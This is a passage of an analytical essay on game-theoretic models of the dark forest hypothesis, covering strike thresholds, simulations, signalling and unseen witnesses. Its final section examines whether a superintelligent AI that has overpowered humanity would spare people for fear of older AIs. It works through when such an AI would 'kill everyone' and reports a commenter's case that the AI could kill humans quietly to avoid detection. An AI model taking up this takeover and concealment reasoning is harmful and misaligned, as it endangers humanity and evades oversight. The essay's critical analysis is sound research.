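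Ou made this argument in the original version of the essay, in April 2026, and withdrew it in September. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption about how fear turns into action contains the conclusion. An ordinary civilisation strikes only when its fear exceeds its threshold. If F(r) is the share of ordinary civilisations that would strike at a level of fear r, each step of the chain is

new r = π + (1 − π)F(r)

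The runaway version sets F(r) equal to r, so thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and some civilisations will strike when they have almost no fear. None of the axioms or conditions requires this. If all civilisations have the threshold of 0.3 from the table, none of the ordinary ones strikes at a fear of 0.1, so fear stays at 0.1 and the chain stops. If the starting fear π were 0.35 instead, all of them would strike at the next step.

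The result can be very sensitive to the share of nervous civilisations. Suppose a fifth of the ordinary ones have a threshold for striking of only 0.05, while the rest keep the threshold of 0.3. Then r rises from 0.1 to 0.28 and stops. If the nervous share is a quarter, r rises to 0.325, which is above everyone's threshold, so all of them strike and r rises to 1. Suspicion can therefore reinforce itself, but to know whether it does, we would need the distribution of thresholds among civilisations that no one has observed.

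### Why hiding needs less

Before a civilisation has met anyone, it can choose whether to broadcast or to hide. Let D be the amount by which broadcasting raises its chance of detection, and E the amount by which detection raises its chance of extinction. Write B for the benefits of open contact and C for the cost of hiding. In Ou's model, hiding is better exactly when

D × E × M > B + C

If ordinary civilisations never attack, only the base threat from the earlier example remains, and detection adds up to 7 percentage points to the chance of extinction. Broadcasting that makes detection just one percentage point more likely then adds up to 0.07 percentage points to that chance. At that maximum, hiding is the better choice unless B and C together exceed 0.07% of the value of survival, which they won't if M is large enough.

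This result doesn't depend on the chain of suspicion, or on strikes usually working. If q were only 0.3, restraint would be risk-dominant, but a detected civilisation would still have up to a 3% chance of being destroyed by a hostile neighbour. Civilisations would therefore stay silent even though they generally wouldn't attack each other. The result does assume that contact doesn't greatly improve a civilisation's chance of survival. If a neighbour could warn a young civilisation about a dangerous technology, for example, the warning might save it, and B would then grow along with M.

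The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, objects that civilisations aren't naturally hidden. Space is mostly transparent, so a civilisation can look for others with telescopes instead of waiting for a radio message. Humans are already thinking about using the Sun's gravity as a lens, which might show mountains and oceans on planets around other stars. Where telescopes fail, a civilisation can send probes. Smith argues that if the most advanced civilisations can see everybody, it would make sense for them to inspect every star and wipe out whoever they found, and that humanity's survival suggests this isn't happening. In terms of the inequality, D is close to zero because keeping quiet makes hardly any difference.

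This works well against the novel, in which a civilisation has a good chance of staying safe until it announces its location, but less well against hiding in general. Smith allows that fear might lead civilisations to avoid building megastructures or powerful spaceships, and this would presumably make them harder to see from far away, even if they couldn't hide from a probe in their own system.

Our survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even at the speed of light, a strike in reply to radio signals that left the Earth a century ago could have reached us by now only from within 50 light years. Hunters who wait for signs of technology may not have had time to strike. As Lane observed, our survival is still evidence against hunters who would not have waited for such signs.

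Smith has a second question. If everyone is hiding to avoid detection, who is doing the killing?

### Two simulated forests

Ou built two simulations to see how civilisations would behave under less idealised conditions than the theorems assume. One tests which strategies natural selection would favour. A hundred civilisations sit at random points on a map whose opposite edges join. Each inherits two traits, whether it broadcasts and whether it strikes whatever it detects, and a fixed share are hostile and always strike. A civilisation can't detect a neighbour until the neighbour's light has had time to arrive. Strikes also travel at light speed, a failed strike brings a return strike, and any strike may reveal the attacker to everyone else. When a civilisation dies, a survivor's offspring replaces it, and survivors with more peaceful contacts are more likely to be the parent. Traits mutate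 in 2% of births. Each setting had twelve runs of 3,000 steps.

With 10% hostile and q = 0.7, the values used in the table, the share of civilisations that broadcast fell from 70% to at most 5% in every run, as the inequality predicts. The share that struck also fell, to at most 2% in every run, even though the theorem shows that striking is risk-dominant at these values.

The theorem and the simulation disagree because they describe different situations. In the theorem, each civilisation has found the other and has to worry about what it will do, whereas in the simulation the one that gets found usually hasn't found anybody. A strike on it carries the same 21% risk of a fatal reply as before, plus some risk of exposure. Waiting is dangerous only if the neighbour later finds you and decides to fire, and a strike is worthwhile only if the chance of that exceeds 30%. The better civilisations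 hide, the less often two of them find each other and the weaker the case for shooting first, so the two halves of the dark forest argument work against each other.

Striking persisted only when Ou made 30% of civilisations hostile, let strikes succeed 95% of the time, and hid the strikes from all other civilisations. In eleven of twelve runs under these conditions, between 15% and 85% of the non-hostile civilisations struck the civilisations they found, and in four runs a majority did. When there were no hostile civilisations and enough to gain from contact, most civilisations kept broadcasting.

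In the other simulation, civilisations reason about whether to hide and whom to attack. They arise at random times and places, start small, and compete for resources with overlapping neighbours. Their capability grows and occasionally jumps fivefold. A stronger attacker is more likely to succeed, and a larger civilisation is easier to find even if it hides. Each civilisation begins by believing that almost nobody strikes and learns from what it sees happen to others. It makes its decisions with the formulas above, extended to neighbours of unequal strength.

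These civilisations learned to hide. Among those that had lived for 100 steps, a median of 10% still broadcast. They also struck a median of 36% of the neighbours they found, and removing the hostile civilisations barely changed this figure, to 37%. Non-hostile civilisations struck 68% of neighbours at least five times smaller than themselves, 60% of those two to five times smaller, 1% of their equals, and none that were larger. Only 13% of newcomers lived for 100 steps. When Ou held every civilisation's capability fixed and equal, none struck first, 87% of newcomers survived, and about 160 civilisations were alive at a time instead of 20.

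This simulated forest is as violent as the novel's, but for a different reason. Equals leave each other alone because each can retaliate, while the strong kill the weak because doing so is safe, takes few resources, and removes a neighbour that may not stay weak. Without the sudden jumps in capability, the median share of neighbours struck fell to 18%. The simulation also offers an answer to Smith's second question, since its established civilisations mostly hide and still do a good deal of the killing. A civilisation can keep quiet and keep its weapons, provided that the weapons aren't conspicuous.

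The amount of violence depends heavily on the resources a strike uses. In the standard setting, these are worth 0.05% of the value of survival. When they were worth 5%, the median share of neighbours struck fell to 1%. The threshold for striking shows why. If the two sides have different chances of success, it becomes 1 − a + K/(bM), where a is the attacker's chance of destroying the target and b is the target's chance of destroying the attacker. Suppose a is 99% and b is 10%. A fear of 1.5% then justifies a strike that uses 0.05% of the value of survival, but it takes a fear of 51% to justify one that uses 5%, because the neighbour could probably do no harm anyway. No one knows how much an interstellar weapon would use up relative to the value of its builder's survival. Ou rightly says that the simulations illustrate the argument and aren't evidence about the universe, but they do show which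 unknown quantities matter.

### Four other versions of the game

Several other writers have modelled the same encounter. Their conclusions range from war in almost every case to war only under special conditions, mostly because they make different assumptions about a strike.

*A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) draws on a school of philosophy according to which words get their meaning from use in a shared context. On this view, learning an unknown language requires watching its speakers use it and interacting with them. Civilisations that can only exchange signals over many years have no shared context, so they can never understand each other's messages. This is a stronger obstacle than the one in Ou's second condition, under which a civilisation may understand a promise of peace but have no reason to believe it. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that, with no way to communicate,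 fear may push both sides into a Hobbesian trap. They conclude that contact is an underestimated threat to human survival, and that the location of an alien civilisation would be dangerous information to spread.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis use a game borrowed from the Cold War to reason from a lack of communication to war. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, a comparison of sixteen treatments of the decision to strike, the computer scientist Harvey Dam (2026) points out that the game's original players are the United States and the Soviet Union and that war is risk-dominant between them. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis carry this over to first contact in words, though they add that it might be premature to conclude that we ought to strike first. The payoffs are therefore those of two powers whose missiles could reach each other in half an hour. If, as Jebari has since suggested, attacking over interstellar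 distances is very difficult, q is low, and the lack of communication no longer favours striking.

According to Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, how civilisations feel about killing matters most. The paper simulates two civilisations that know each other's location and whose technology grows along an S-shaped curve. Attacks arrive instantly, and always succeed if the attacker is stronger and the target is within range. Losing one's own civilisation carries a penalty of 1. Attacking carries no penalty for "selfish" civilisations and a moral penalty of 0.1 for "weakly universalist" ones. Some civilisations assume that the other side acts at random. Others reason one level higher, and treat the other side as a rational player that assumes they act at random.

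In the crucial experiment, a strong civilisation thinks that a weaker one may overtake it. Selfish civilisations always attacked, while mildly moral ones never did if they treated the other side as rational and knew that it shared their morals. When they thought there was a 50% chance that it was selfish, they attacked up to about 23% of the time, mainly when they were fairly sure it would overtake them. The margin of error on that figure is nearly 25 percentage points, so the exact rate is unreliable. But the effect is probably real, because attacks appear in every row of results where the strong civilisation was surest of losing its lead, and there were none when it knew the other's morals. Mildly moral civilisations also attacked when they assumed the other side acted at random. Reasoning one level higher, by treating it as rational, stopped these attacks unless they doubted its motives.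 Uncertainty about intentions therefore seems to cause the attacks more than clever reasoning does.

The universal war among selfish civilisations follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. In the notation used above, a stronger attacker has q = 1 and K = 0, so r* is 0 and any fear at all is enough to prompt an attack. The moral cost raises r* to roughly 0.1. Kuusela and Roy mention the opposing view that a target could partly survive a strike, or grow stronger than its attacker while the strike is on its way, and they acknowledge that their model is a special case without such delays. However, the delays are a large part of the problem at interstellar distances.

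In *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, Navarro and Pereau (2026) turn scenes from Liu's books into a series of games. According to Dam, they find that hiding is strictly dominant, meaning it is better whatever the other side does. The result is this strong because they assume that a civilisation that reveals its position invites destruction, either by the other player or by an unknown civilisation. Ou assumes only a small extra chance of dying, so Ou's result is more conditional.

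In another of their games, many civilisations each want a newly discovered planet destroyed but would prefer that someone else do it, which game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. If an attack uses resources worth c and the planet's destruction is worth v to each civilisation, the probability that at least one attacks approaches 1 − c/v as their number grows. If c is 5% of v, that limit is 95%. They conclude that a "world-killer" will always emerge, which is a little too strong unless c is zero, but the game still offers another possible answer to Smith's question about who does the killing. It assumes that every civilisation wants the planet destroyed and that the attack is anonymous. If others could trace the attack to its source, the attacker might lose far more than the resources used to launch it.

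The last of the four models, Kwan Hong Tan's *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian Game* (2026), is the closest to Ou's. Dam reports that a civilisation receiving a signal from another strikes first if and only if μ is at least C/D. Presumably, μ is the receiver's belief that the sender is hostile, C is the cost of striking, and D is the damage that a strike would prevent. Tan also concludes that the dark forest requires first strikes that work. The apparent difference is the extra term 1 − q in Ou's formula. If C covers only the cost of the weapon, a low C and a large D make almost any suspicion sufficient for a strike. If C includes the danger of a failed strike, as it should, the threshold can't fall so far, and the two models largely agree.

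The models behind all of these thresholds, including Ou's, take q as given, so they don't show whether a strike across interstellar space would usually work. In most of the models, this determines whether two equal civilisations would fight.

### Signals that cost something

Promises alone don't help in these models, because a hostile civilisation can make them too. A signal might help if hostile civilisations would have to give up too much to fake it. The economist Michael Spence made this idea famous with a model in which education shows employers that a worker is able, because it is harder for less able workers to get. Ou applies it to a population of peaceful and hostile civilisations. An equilibrium in which only the peaceful ones send the signal exists if and only if they give up no more than the other side's trust is worth by sending it, and hostile ones would give up at least that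 much. If trust is worth 10, a signal that requires a peaceful civilisation to give up 6 and a hostile one to give up 15 would work. It would not work if both had to give up 6, since both would send it.

The suggested signals are irreversible disarmament, gifts of resources and disclosure of one's technology. Disarmament looks the most promising, since a hostile civilisation would give up all the conquests it was planning, while a peaceful one would give up only its defences. The neighbour would need to see, from light years away, that the weapons were gone and that there was no second stockpile. It would also have to recognise the act as disarmament, which isn't guaranteed if Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis are right about meaning. However, an act that physically removes a danger needs less interpretation than a sentence does.

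In an equilibrium where every peaceful civilisation signals, silence proves hostility, so a peaceful civilisation that had been hiding would look like an enemy when found. Disarming to signal peace also makes a civilisation weak, and in the simulation with reasoning civilisations, weakness was the surest way to attract a strike from neighbours that weren't hostile. Even if the signal reassures its intended recipient, it does nothing about any others that might be watching.

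## Adding civilisations that neither side has detected

A civilisation that has found one neighbour can't be sure there are no others. Anyone within range might see a strike or a gift and respond to it. Dam describes this as an open roster, meaning no player can know that its list of other players is complete.

Most models of the decision to strike have a closed roster instead. Of the sixteen treatments Dam compared, nine are about civilisations and seven come from the study of human conflict. Ten keep to a fixed list of players throughout, including those of Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis and Kuusela and Roy. Adding a third party doesn't by itself open the roster. In one of the ten, an attacker faces two possible victims, but all three know that nobody else is there. Three of the other six bring in unseen agents in some of their games or simulations, and the remaining three do so only in words.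 (Dam did not choose the sixteen by any rule, so the proportion says little about the literature as a whole.)

### Witnesses to an attack

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, drew on the history of nuclear deterrence to argue that rational civilisations would rarely attack a stranger just because it might one day become dangerous. To attack safely, a civilisation would have to identify everything that mattered, hit it hard enough, and permanently destroy the victim's ability to hit back. Even then, a civilisation the attacker had never detected might decide that the attacker was too dangerous to leave alone. Korhonen thinks any such undetected civilisations would probably be relatives, such as colonies of the victim's species or the attacker's own, because independent species are likely to be rare.

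The paper has one equation:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no witness acts)

If the attacker is 95% sure of each of the four, the chance of punishment is 18.5%, and if it is 90% sure, the chance is 34%. For comparison, Korhonen cites a study that treats the ability to destroy ten cities as enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 7.9% of the country's population, so Korhonen suggests that the prospect of losing between 1% and 10% of everything might deter an advanced civilisation.

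The four probabilities are suppositions, and only the last concerns undetected civilisations. With the other three at 95%, the risk is 14.3% even without witnesses, so the witnesses add only about four percentage points. The equation also treats every shortfall from 100% as certain punishment, although Korhonen concedes that survivors might be unable or unwilling to retaliate. Retaliation might also be slow. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 survivors whose numbers grew by 1% a year would reach seven billion in a little over 700 years, but the correct figure is about 1,400.

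More importantly, the equation covers only the danger of attacking, and a civilisation also has to consider the danger of waiting. The two-player example in which strikes succeed 70% of the time includes both dangers, and an attacker there ran a 21% risk of destruction. Adding a separate 10% chance that a witness destroys the attacker raises this risk to about 29%, and raises the level of fear needed to justify a strike from 30% to 41%. Witnesses therefore make restraint more attractive, but a sufficiently frightened civilisation would still strike.

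Korhonen has a better argument, based on distance. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the Galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. An attack prompted by something the attacker saw would arrive at least 400 years after the event, by which time the victim might have colonies and weapons of its own. With 100,000 civilisations, the delay would be almost 900 years. If civilisations are close enough together for an attacker to avoid this problem, there are probably many of them, so the attacker has to worry about more possible witnesses.

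Civilisations that witness an attack are a danger to the attacker only if some of them would act against it. A witness that does so also risks retaliation. Korhonen replies that taking this risk against a proven aggressor is different from taking it against a stranger. That seems right, but only if the witness can tell where the attack came from.

In *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015), Chao Yu also thinks that an attacker should worry about who is watching. In a passage that Dam quotes, a hunter shoots a child in the forest, and more capable hunters may then come looking for the shooter. Yu concludes that a civilisation which discovers another should reduce its outside contact and conceal itself from unknown risks, instead of observing or eliminating what it has found. Yu therefore agrees with Liu about hiding but not about attacking. In the *Dark Forest Theory* simulation where strikes could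 expose the attacker to everyone, hiding likewise spread and striking almost died out.

But Yu's rule is hard to combine with Korhonen's deterrent. If every civilisation followed it, the witnesses would stay hidden too, and an attacker who knew this would have nothing to fear from them. Deterrence requires that some civilisations be willing to reveal themselves to punish an aggressor, or at least that attackers be unable to rule this out.

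### From one neighbour to many

Undetected civilisations might also be reassuring. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that if we observed a civilisation nearby, we should conclude that there are many others we haven't observed. Since none of them has attacked us, some mechanism may prevent such attacks. If we and the neighbour then both assume that the other is unlikely to attack, we avoid the Hobbesian trap that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis described earlier.

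Finding one civilisation nearby is fairly strong evidence that there are many. Suppose the Galaxy has either a thousand civilisations or a million, scattered at random through a disc of the size Korhonen uses. The chance of at least one within 100 light years of us is about 0.05% if there are a thousand and about 41% if there are a million. Finding one that close therefore favours the larger number by a factor of almost 800. Someone who had thought a thousand was 100 times more likely than a million should now give a million a probability of about 89%.

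This assumes that civilisations are scattered at random. Two might instead be close together because one is a colony of the other, or because life spread from one planet to both. An unusual neighbour is less of a problem. IFLScience's *The Eschatian Hypothesis* reports the astronomer David Kipping's suggestion that the first aliens we encounter will probably be atypical. If only unusual civilisations are easy to detect, finding one nearby is a reason to expect even more that we can't detect, although it tells us less about how they behave.

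The inference from many civilisations to a mechanism that restrains them is much weaker. A strike in reply to our radio signals could have reached us by now only if it came from within about 50 light years. Even with a million civilisations in the Galaxy, there is only about a 6% chance that any of them, apart from the neighbour we had found, is that close. So if every one of them attacked any source of radio signals as soon as it could, there would still be about a 94% chance that nobody had attacked us yet. If none of them ever attacked, the chance would be 100%. The likelihood ratio is 0.94, so our survival hardly helps us to choose between the two hypotheses.

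As Lane observed, our survival is better evidence about civilisations that could have destroyed the Earth before anyone here built a radio. Perhaps something does restrain them, or perhaps they tolerate microbes and fish but may not tolerate us.

Why civilisations leave each other alone also matters, though Jebari and Asker's argument is meant to work whatever the reason. If attackers fear witnesses, or if interstellar weapons don't work, we would have some protection from the neighbour as well. If civilisations leave each other alone only because they rarely find each other, that protection would end with the discovery. The neighbour would also have to reason as we do. Peace is an equilibrium even in the two-player game once each side expects the other not to attack, so the many undetected civilisations have to give each side a reason to expect that.

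### Dam's result

Korhonen expects unseen civilisations to punish an attacker, while Jebari and Asker expect something to restrain them. Dam assumes almost nothing about them and works out how much a civilisation can still conclude. Dam's model applies to agents in general, including AI systems that don't know which other agents exist.

Call the civilisation that has to choose the decider, and the one it has found the neighbour. There is a first step and then n later steps. The decider wants to last as long as possible, so its score for a course of action is the expected number of steps at whose start it still exists. It picks one of three courses and keeps to it:

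- strike the neighbour in every step while the neighbour is there
- collaborate with the neighbour
- do neither

If nobody attacks the decider, it survives each step with probability a, or possibly a higher probability if the neighbour returns its collaboration. Nobody attacks it in the first step, but the neighbour may attack it in any later step. Agents that the decider has never observed may also attack it, attack the neighbour, or help the decider survive. They may do so in response to the decider's actions or regardless of them, and any attack may fail.

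Replies take time to arrive, but even a careful search can't rule out a civilisation nearby, so a reply might arrive in the next step.

Dam counts the decider as knowing that one course is at least as good as another only if this holds in every situation consistent with what it has observed. With two or more later steps, it can then know this only when it has observed that the other course would destroy it. This is a very demanding standard, and few ordinary decisions would meet it. (If unseen agents can attack but not help, hindsight sometimes does better. In one of Dam's examples, a civilisation that has struck an aggressor and then seen no interference for three later steps can work out that doing neither would have given it less time.)

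The result about probabilities is more useful. Suppose one course would give the decider m more steps than another if no unseen agent acted. The result concerns how likely interference can be before those extra steps stop being a good reason to choose the first course.

Any course that wouldn't itself destroy the decider gives it more than 1 + a steps. It exists at the start of the first step, it has probability a of existing at the start of the next, and after that it always has some chance of surviving. At the other extreme, if unseen agents made every later step safe, it would get 1 + a + a(n − 1). So unseen agents can put the other course ahead by almost a(n − 1), but no more. If w is the probability that they act, the expected advantage of the original course is, at worst, close to

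(1 − w)m − wa(n − 1)

This is zero when w equals the threshold

m/(m + a(n − 1))

If w is at or below this value, the original course has the higher expected score whatever else the decider believes about the unseen agents. If w is above it, the other course has the higher expected score under some of those beliefs.

The threshold is always below one half, because the advantage m that a course has without interference is always smaller than the advantage a(n − 1) that interference could give its rival. This follows because both courses must score between the same two extremes even when nobody interferes.

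### An attacker that is certain to attack

The result holds even when the case for striking first looks overwhelming. Suppose the decider knows that its neighbour will attack it in every later step, and that each attack has a 99% chance of succeeding. Each of the decider's own strikes has a 90% chance of succeeding, and *a* is 90%.

Over two later steps, doing neither gives the decider 1 + 0.9 + 0.008 steps, or 1.91. The last term is tiny because the decider must survive an attack to reach the final step. If it strikes at once, there is only a 10% chance that the neighbour is still there to attack, and the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.73, or 2.63. So m is 0.722, a(n − 1) is 0.9, and the threshold is 0.722/1.622, or 0.445. A decider that gives interference a 40% chance should strike. If it gives interference a 50% chance, whether it should strike depends on what it thinks the unseen agents would do.

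Over 200 later steps, the threshold is only 0.039. The decider has a 10% chance of dying in each step even if it gets rid of the aggressor, so striking gains it only about 7.3 steps. Unseen agents that kept it safe throughout could give it up to 179 more. The low threshold therefore depends on the possibility of extremely capable helpers, as the table shows.

| What unseen agents may do | Threshold over 2 later steps | Over 6 | Over 200 |
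|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the decider, strike the neighbour or help the decider | 0.445 | 0.398 | 0.039 |
| Attack the decider or strike the neighbour, but not help the decider | 0.471 | 0.473 | 0.474 |

Weaker help has an intermediate effect. If help could raise the decider's chance of getting through a step only to 95%, Dam's formula gives a threshold of about 0.30 over 200 later steps. A civilisation that has good reason to think nobody could make it nearly immortal can therefore disregard the 0.039 figure.

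### How a strike could make its author safer

The worst case for striking involves agents that attack a civilisation because it struck someone. The worst case for doing neither involves agents that spare a civilisation because it attacked its neighbour, which is harder to imagine. One possible reason is fear, but Dam uses an effect called displacement to prove that fear isn't necessary.

In Dam's example, the neighbour is harmless, but there are two hostile agents that the decider hasn't observed. The stronger agent knows where the decider is and has a single attack, with a 99% chance of success against a target that is still there. The decider has a 90% chance of still being there when the attack lands, so attacking it is worth 0.891 to the stronger agent, counting a certain kill as 1. Attacking elsewhere is worth 0.847. If the decider does neither, the stronger agent attacks it.

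If the decider strikes its neighbour, it reveals itself to the weaker agent, which attacks at once with a 10% chance of success. This attack would land just before the strong agent's, so the strong agent is slightly less likely to find the decider alive. That lowers the value of attacking the decider to 0.803, and the strong agent uses its attack elsewhere. The decider expects to be alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes, and 1.97 if it does neither.

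The effect resembles one predator interfering with another, or a firm slightly ahead in a patent race deterring its rivals. It occurs in this example only because the strong agent's alternative is worth between 0.803 and 0.891 and the strong agent can anticipate the weak one's attack. The example does not justify attacking a harmless neighbour in the hope of attracting a weak attacker. But it does show that restraint is not always the safe choice when unseen agents may be watching, although Korhonen's and Yu's arguments might suggest that it is.

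### What restores a firmer answer

The decider can conclude more if it can rule out some kinds of unseen agent. In the simplest case, no unseen agent acts at all. The decider and its neighbour are then effectively the only players, so facts about the neighbour are enough to reach a conclusion, as in the two-player models.

A less drastic assumption is that unseen agents may attack the decider or the neighbour but never help the decider, and that their actions don't depend on what the decider does. The decider can then know that one course of action is at least as good as another if it is at least as good over the full period and over every shorter one. This comparison must hold whether or not another agent destroys the neighbour, and whenever that happens. The shorter periods matter because an unseen attack might destroy the decider at any step.

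Dam gives an example of a comparison that fails this test. The neighbour will attack once in any case. Striking it might prevent that attack, but a failed strike leads to more attacks later. Over six later steps, doing neither gives 3.56 steps and striking gives 3.34. If an unseen agent also attacks the decider from the second later step onwards, whatever the decider has done, with a 50% chance of success each time, striking becomes the better choice, by 2.65 steps to 2.62. This is because the decider is now less likely to survive long enough to face the later attacks that a failed strike provokes.

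Distance also helps, by delaying any reply. Against the certain attacker over six later steps, the threshold is 0.398 if a reply could land in the first later step, 0.525 if none could land before the third, and 0.768 if none could land before the fifth. A civilisation can't rule out that someone is close enough to reply sooner, but it might have good evidence that this is unlikely.

Ruling out help from unseen agents makes a large difference to the case for collaboration. Suppose the neighbour returns any collaboration and never attacks, and that collaborating makes every later step safe unless an unseen agent attacks. Over sixty later steps, collaborating is better than neither collaborating nor attacking if the probability of interference is below 0.459 when unseen agents may help the decider, or below 0.85 when they may not. A good partner is hard to replace without outside help, so collaborating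 can still be the better choice when interference is likely.

### How much this should change a decision

Dam's result limits the case for striking, collaborating and doing nothing in the same way, so it isn't a reason to choose any of them. The exact numbers depend on Dam's assumptions that attacks either destroy their target or do nothing, that a strike takes no resources, and that the chances never change. For the main result, Dam also assumes that the decider can't change its mind after the first step, but shows that the limit of one half still holds if it can.

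A civilisation that hasn't found everyone can still follow the answer that the facts about its neighbour support, if it has good grounds for putting the probability of interference below the threshold. Evidence about how common civilisations are could supply such grounds. At Korhonen's highest density, a million in the Galaxy, there is about a 6% chance that an undetected civilisation lives within 50 light years, close enough to reply within a century. That is well below 0.445, although attacks already on their way from farther off and probes stationed nearby would add to it.

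Even if the probability is above the threshold, the original answer may still be right, because only some beliefs about the unseen agents reverse it. In the example of the certain attacker, doing neither can become better than striking only if the decider expects unseen agents to treat it worse for striking. Agents that would behave the same way whatever the decider did can't reverse the answer. Korhonen and Yu offer a reason to expect worse treatment, since witnesses have grounds to fear a civilisation that shoots. Without such a reason, there is no obvious case for assuming that interference would favour one course over the other.

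In a second paper of September 2026, *When Does a Dark Forest Emerge?*, Kwan Hong Tan approached the same problem differently, by specifying how the other civilisations behave and simulating the results. As Dam describes the model, civilisations enter and leave a bounded galaxy, and an attack makes those nearby more hostile. Tan found that a dark forest emerges only under some conditions. The simulation can show how violence might spread through a population, which Dam's threshold can't, but its results depend on the rule for how witnesses react. Tan's attackers also consider only whether their target might retaliate, not how anyone else might react. Witnesses can therefore make the galaxy more violent after an attack but can't deter one, so the model can't test Korhonen's claim that witnesses would deter attacks.

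## Would an AI restrain itself out of fear of older, unseen AIs?

Some writers hope that undetected civilisations would also deter a superintelligent AI built on Earth, one that could overpower humanity and had no wish of its own to keep people alive. *ASI Game Theory*, a forum post from 2025, outlines the argument. Such an AI would probably not be the first in the universe. Older ones would be more capable, and some might destroy any newcomer they caught behaving aggressively. The newcomer couldn't rule this out, so it would do better to cooperate.

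The argument can be made stronger. If most potentially habitable planets are older than the Earth, as Lane says, AIs elsewhere could have had a long head start. An AI that wiped out its makers would have shown how it treats weaker parties, and an older AI might therefore stop it before it grew stronger. Sparing humanity would mean giving up only one planet, and the AI could change its mind later, whereas it couldn't undo an extinction. So the AI could have reason to spare humanity even if it thought punishment unlikely, as long as the risk outweighed the tiny gain.

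Suppose the AI has already taken control of the Earth. Let p be the probability that an older agent is close enough to reach it, d the probability that such an agent finds out what happened to the humans, and s the probability that it then destroys the AI for killing them. Let L be what the AI would lose, and G what it gains by killing everyone. Sparing humanity is better when

p × d × s × L > G

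G may be larger than one planet, because leaving people alive could slow the AI's first factories. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay makes about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently unreachable. Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million after allowing for expanding rival civilisations.

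Let G be that gain and L be everything the AI could ever have. If p, d and s are each 1%, the chance of punishment is one in a million, and the expected loss is 100 times the gain. The AI therefore spares us, even though it is 99.9999% sure that nobody would punish it.

### An equal and opposite fear

The example leaves out anyone who would punish the AI for sparing us. An older agent might think that an AI which leaves its makers alive is careless, since they could build a second, more dangerous one. Let r be the probability that an older agent who finds out that the AI spared its makers destroys it for doing so. Sparing humanity is now better when

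p × d × (s − r) × L > G

If r is also 1%, the two fears cancel. All that remains is the small gain from killing everyone, so the AI kills everyone.

The argument fails even if the two fears only nearly cancel. With the other numbers unchanged, the AI spares us only if s exceeds r by more than 0.01 percentage points. If s is 1%, the AI spares us when r is 0.98% and kills us when r is 0.995%. No one could estimate such probabilities that precisely, but the AI might have a rough reason to think that one is much larger than the other. If r were 0.5%, the expected loss from killing us would still be 50 times the gain. The argument therefore needs some reason to expect that more agents would punish cruelty than mercy.

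*ASI Game Theory* says that fear of older AIs favours "cooperative or non-expansionist" newcomers, but only cooperation helps us. Older AIs would presumably care most about threats to themselves. A newcomer that killed everyone on Earth and then stayed there might worry them less than one that spared humanity and spread through the Galaxy.

### Infinite penalties

According to the post, the reward for hostile expansion is finite because resources are limited, while the risk is "potentially infinite". But if resources are limited, they also limit what the AI can lose by being destroyed. A commenter adds that, depending on what the AI values, the reverse could be closer to the truth, with a finite risk and a potentially infinite reward.

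If L is infinite, any chance of punishment above zero is enough for the argument, provided r is zero. But r is presumably above zero too, so both choices have an infinite expected loss, and the inequality can't rank them because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Evidence doesn't help either, because even if agents who punish cruelty were a thousand times more common than agents who punish mercy, both expected losses would still be infinite. The AI could instead minimise its chance of the infinite loss, but then it would give up everything else it wanted in order to lower that chance by one in a trillion.

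A forum post called *The Simulation Gambit* illustrates the mistake. It describes a game in which an AI meets another that may be a cooperator, a defector or a "honeypot", a fake that simulators have planted as a test. Cooperating gets the AI 10, −5 or 10 in those three cases, and defecting gets it 15, 0 or minus infinity. The post concludes that defection is dominated, meaning never the better choice, whatever the AI believes about real AIs. But defection does better against both a real cooperator and a real defector. If the honeypot penalty were −100, cooperating would be better only when the chance of a honeypot was above about 4.3%. The infinite penalty removes the need to ask whether the chance is that high, because any chance above zero then favours cooperating.

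### The same premise, opposite advice

Other writers also consider older, stronger AIs that nobody has seen, but reach quite different conclusions. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced civilisation we meet is likely to be an AI, and that it would threaten our existence. One reason is that it might want the Earth's resources or to stop us from expanding first. The other is the dark forest argument.

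In one of Naudé's games, aliens near Proxima Centauri pick up a signal from Earth and can either strike or do nothing. If they do nothing, Earth can strike them. Whoever strikes gains by removing a future danger, and the victim's payoff is minus infinity. If neither strikes, both get zero. Earth would strike if it had the chance, so the aliens strike first. In this game a strike never fails and takes no resources. No one else sees it either, so the game leaves out the witnesses that deterrence depends on. Dam's result about unseen agents is a reason to distrust such a firm answer.

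Naudé concludes that we should speed up AI development, keep the economy growing, and put more effort into explaining why we see no aliens, perhaps staying quiet in the meantime. Without advanced AI, humanity may eventually be wiped out by an alien one, whereas with it we would have at least a small chance of survival. But Naudé accepts that an AI built on Earth might kill us. If extinction has a value of minus infinity, as it does in the game, then building AI quickly and not building it both have an expected value of minus infinity, so we can't choose between them by comparing expected values.

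If the losses are finite, the timing matters. Naudé cites an estimate that we will meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years. Taking another century to make AI safe would hardly affect that risk, though the delay might matter more if someone hostile had already noticed us. Naudé acknowledges that both arguments may reflect human biases, and cites a suggestion by Gale and colleagues that AIs may prefer to collaborate with one another or keep apart.

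A commenter on *ASI Game Theory* argues that the deterrence argument also gives a new AI a reason to disable or kill us, if it can do so without making an extraordinary amount of noise. The AI fears older AIs because they might stop it from achieving its aims, and humans would also stop it if they could. The commenter thinks avoiding extraordinary noise might be easy, given how much our wars and radio signals already make. The post's author replied that older AIs would probably treat any such conflict as an unfriendly act.

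That reply works only if the older AIs find out. The inequality used the same d for both choices, but a quiet killing might be hard to detect, while billions of living humans with radio transmitters would keep giving away the AI's position. An AI that mainly feared being found could decide that leaving us alive was too dangerous.

### Recruiting the punishers

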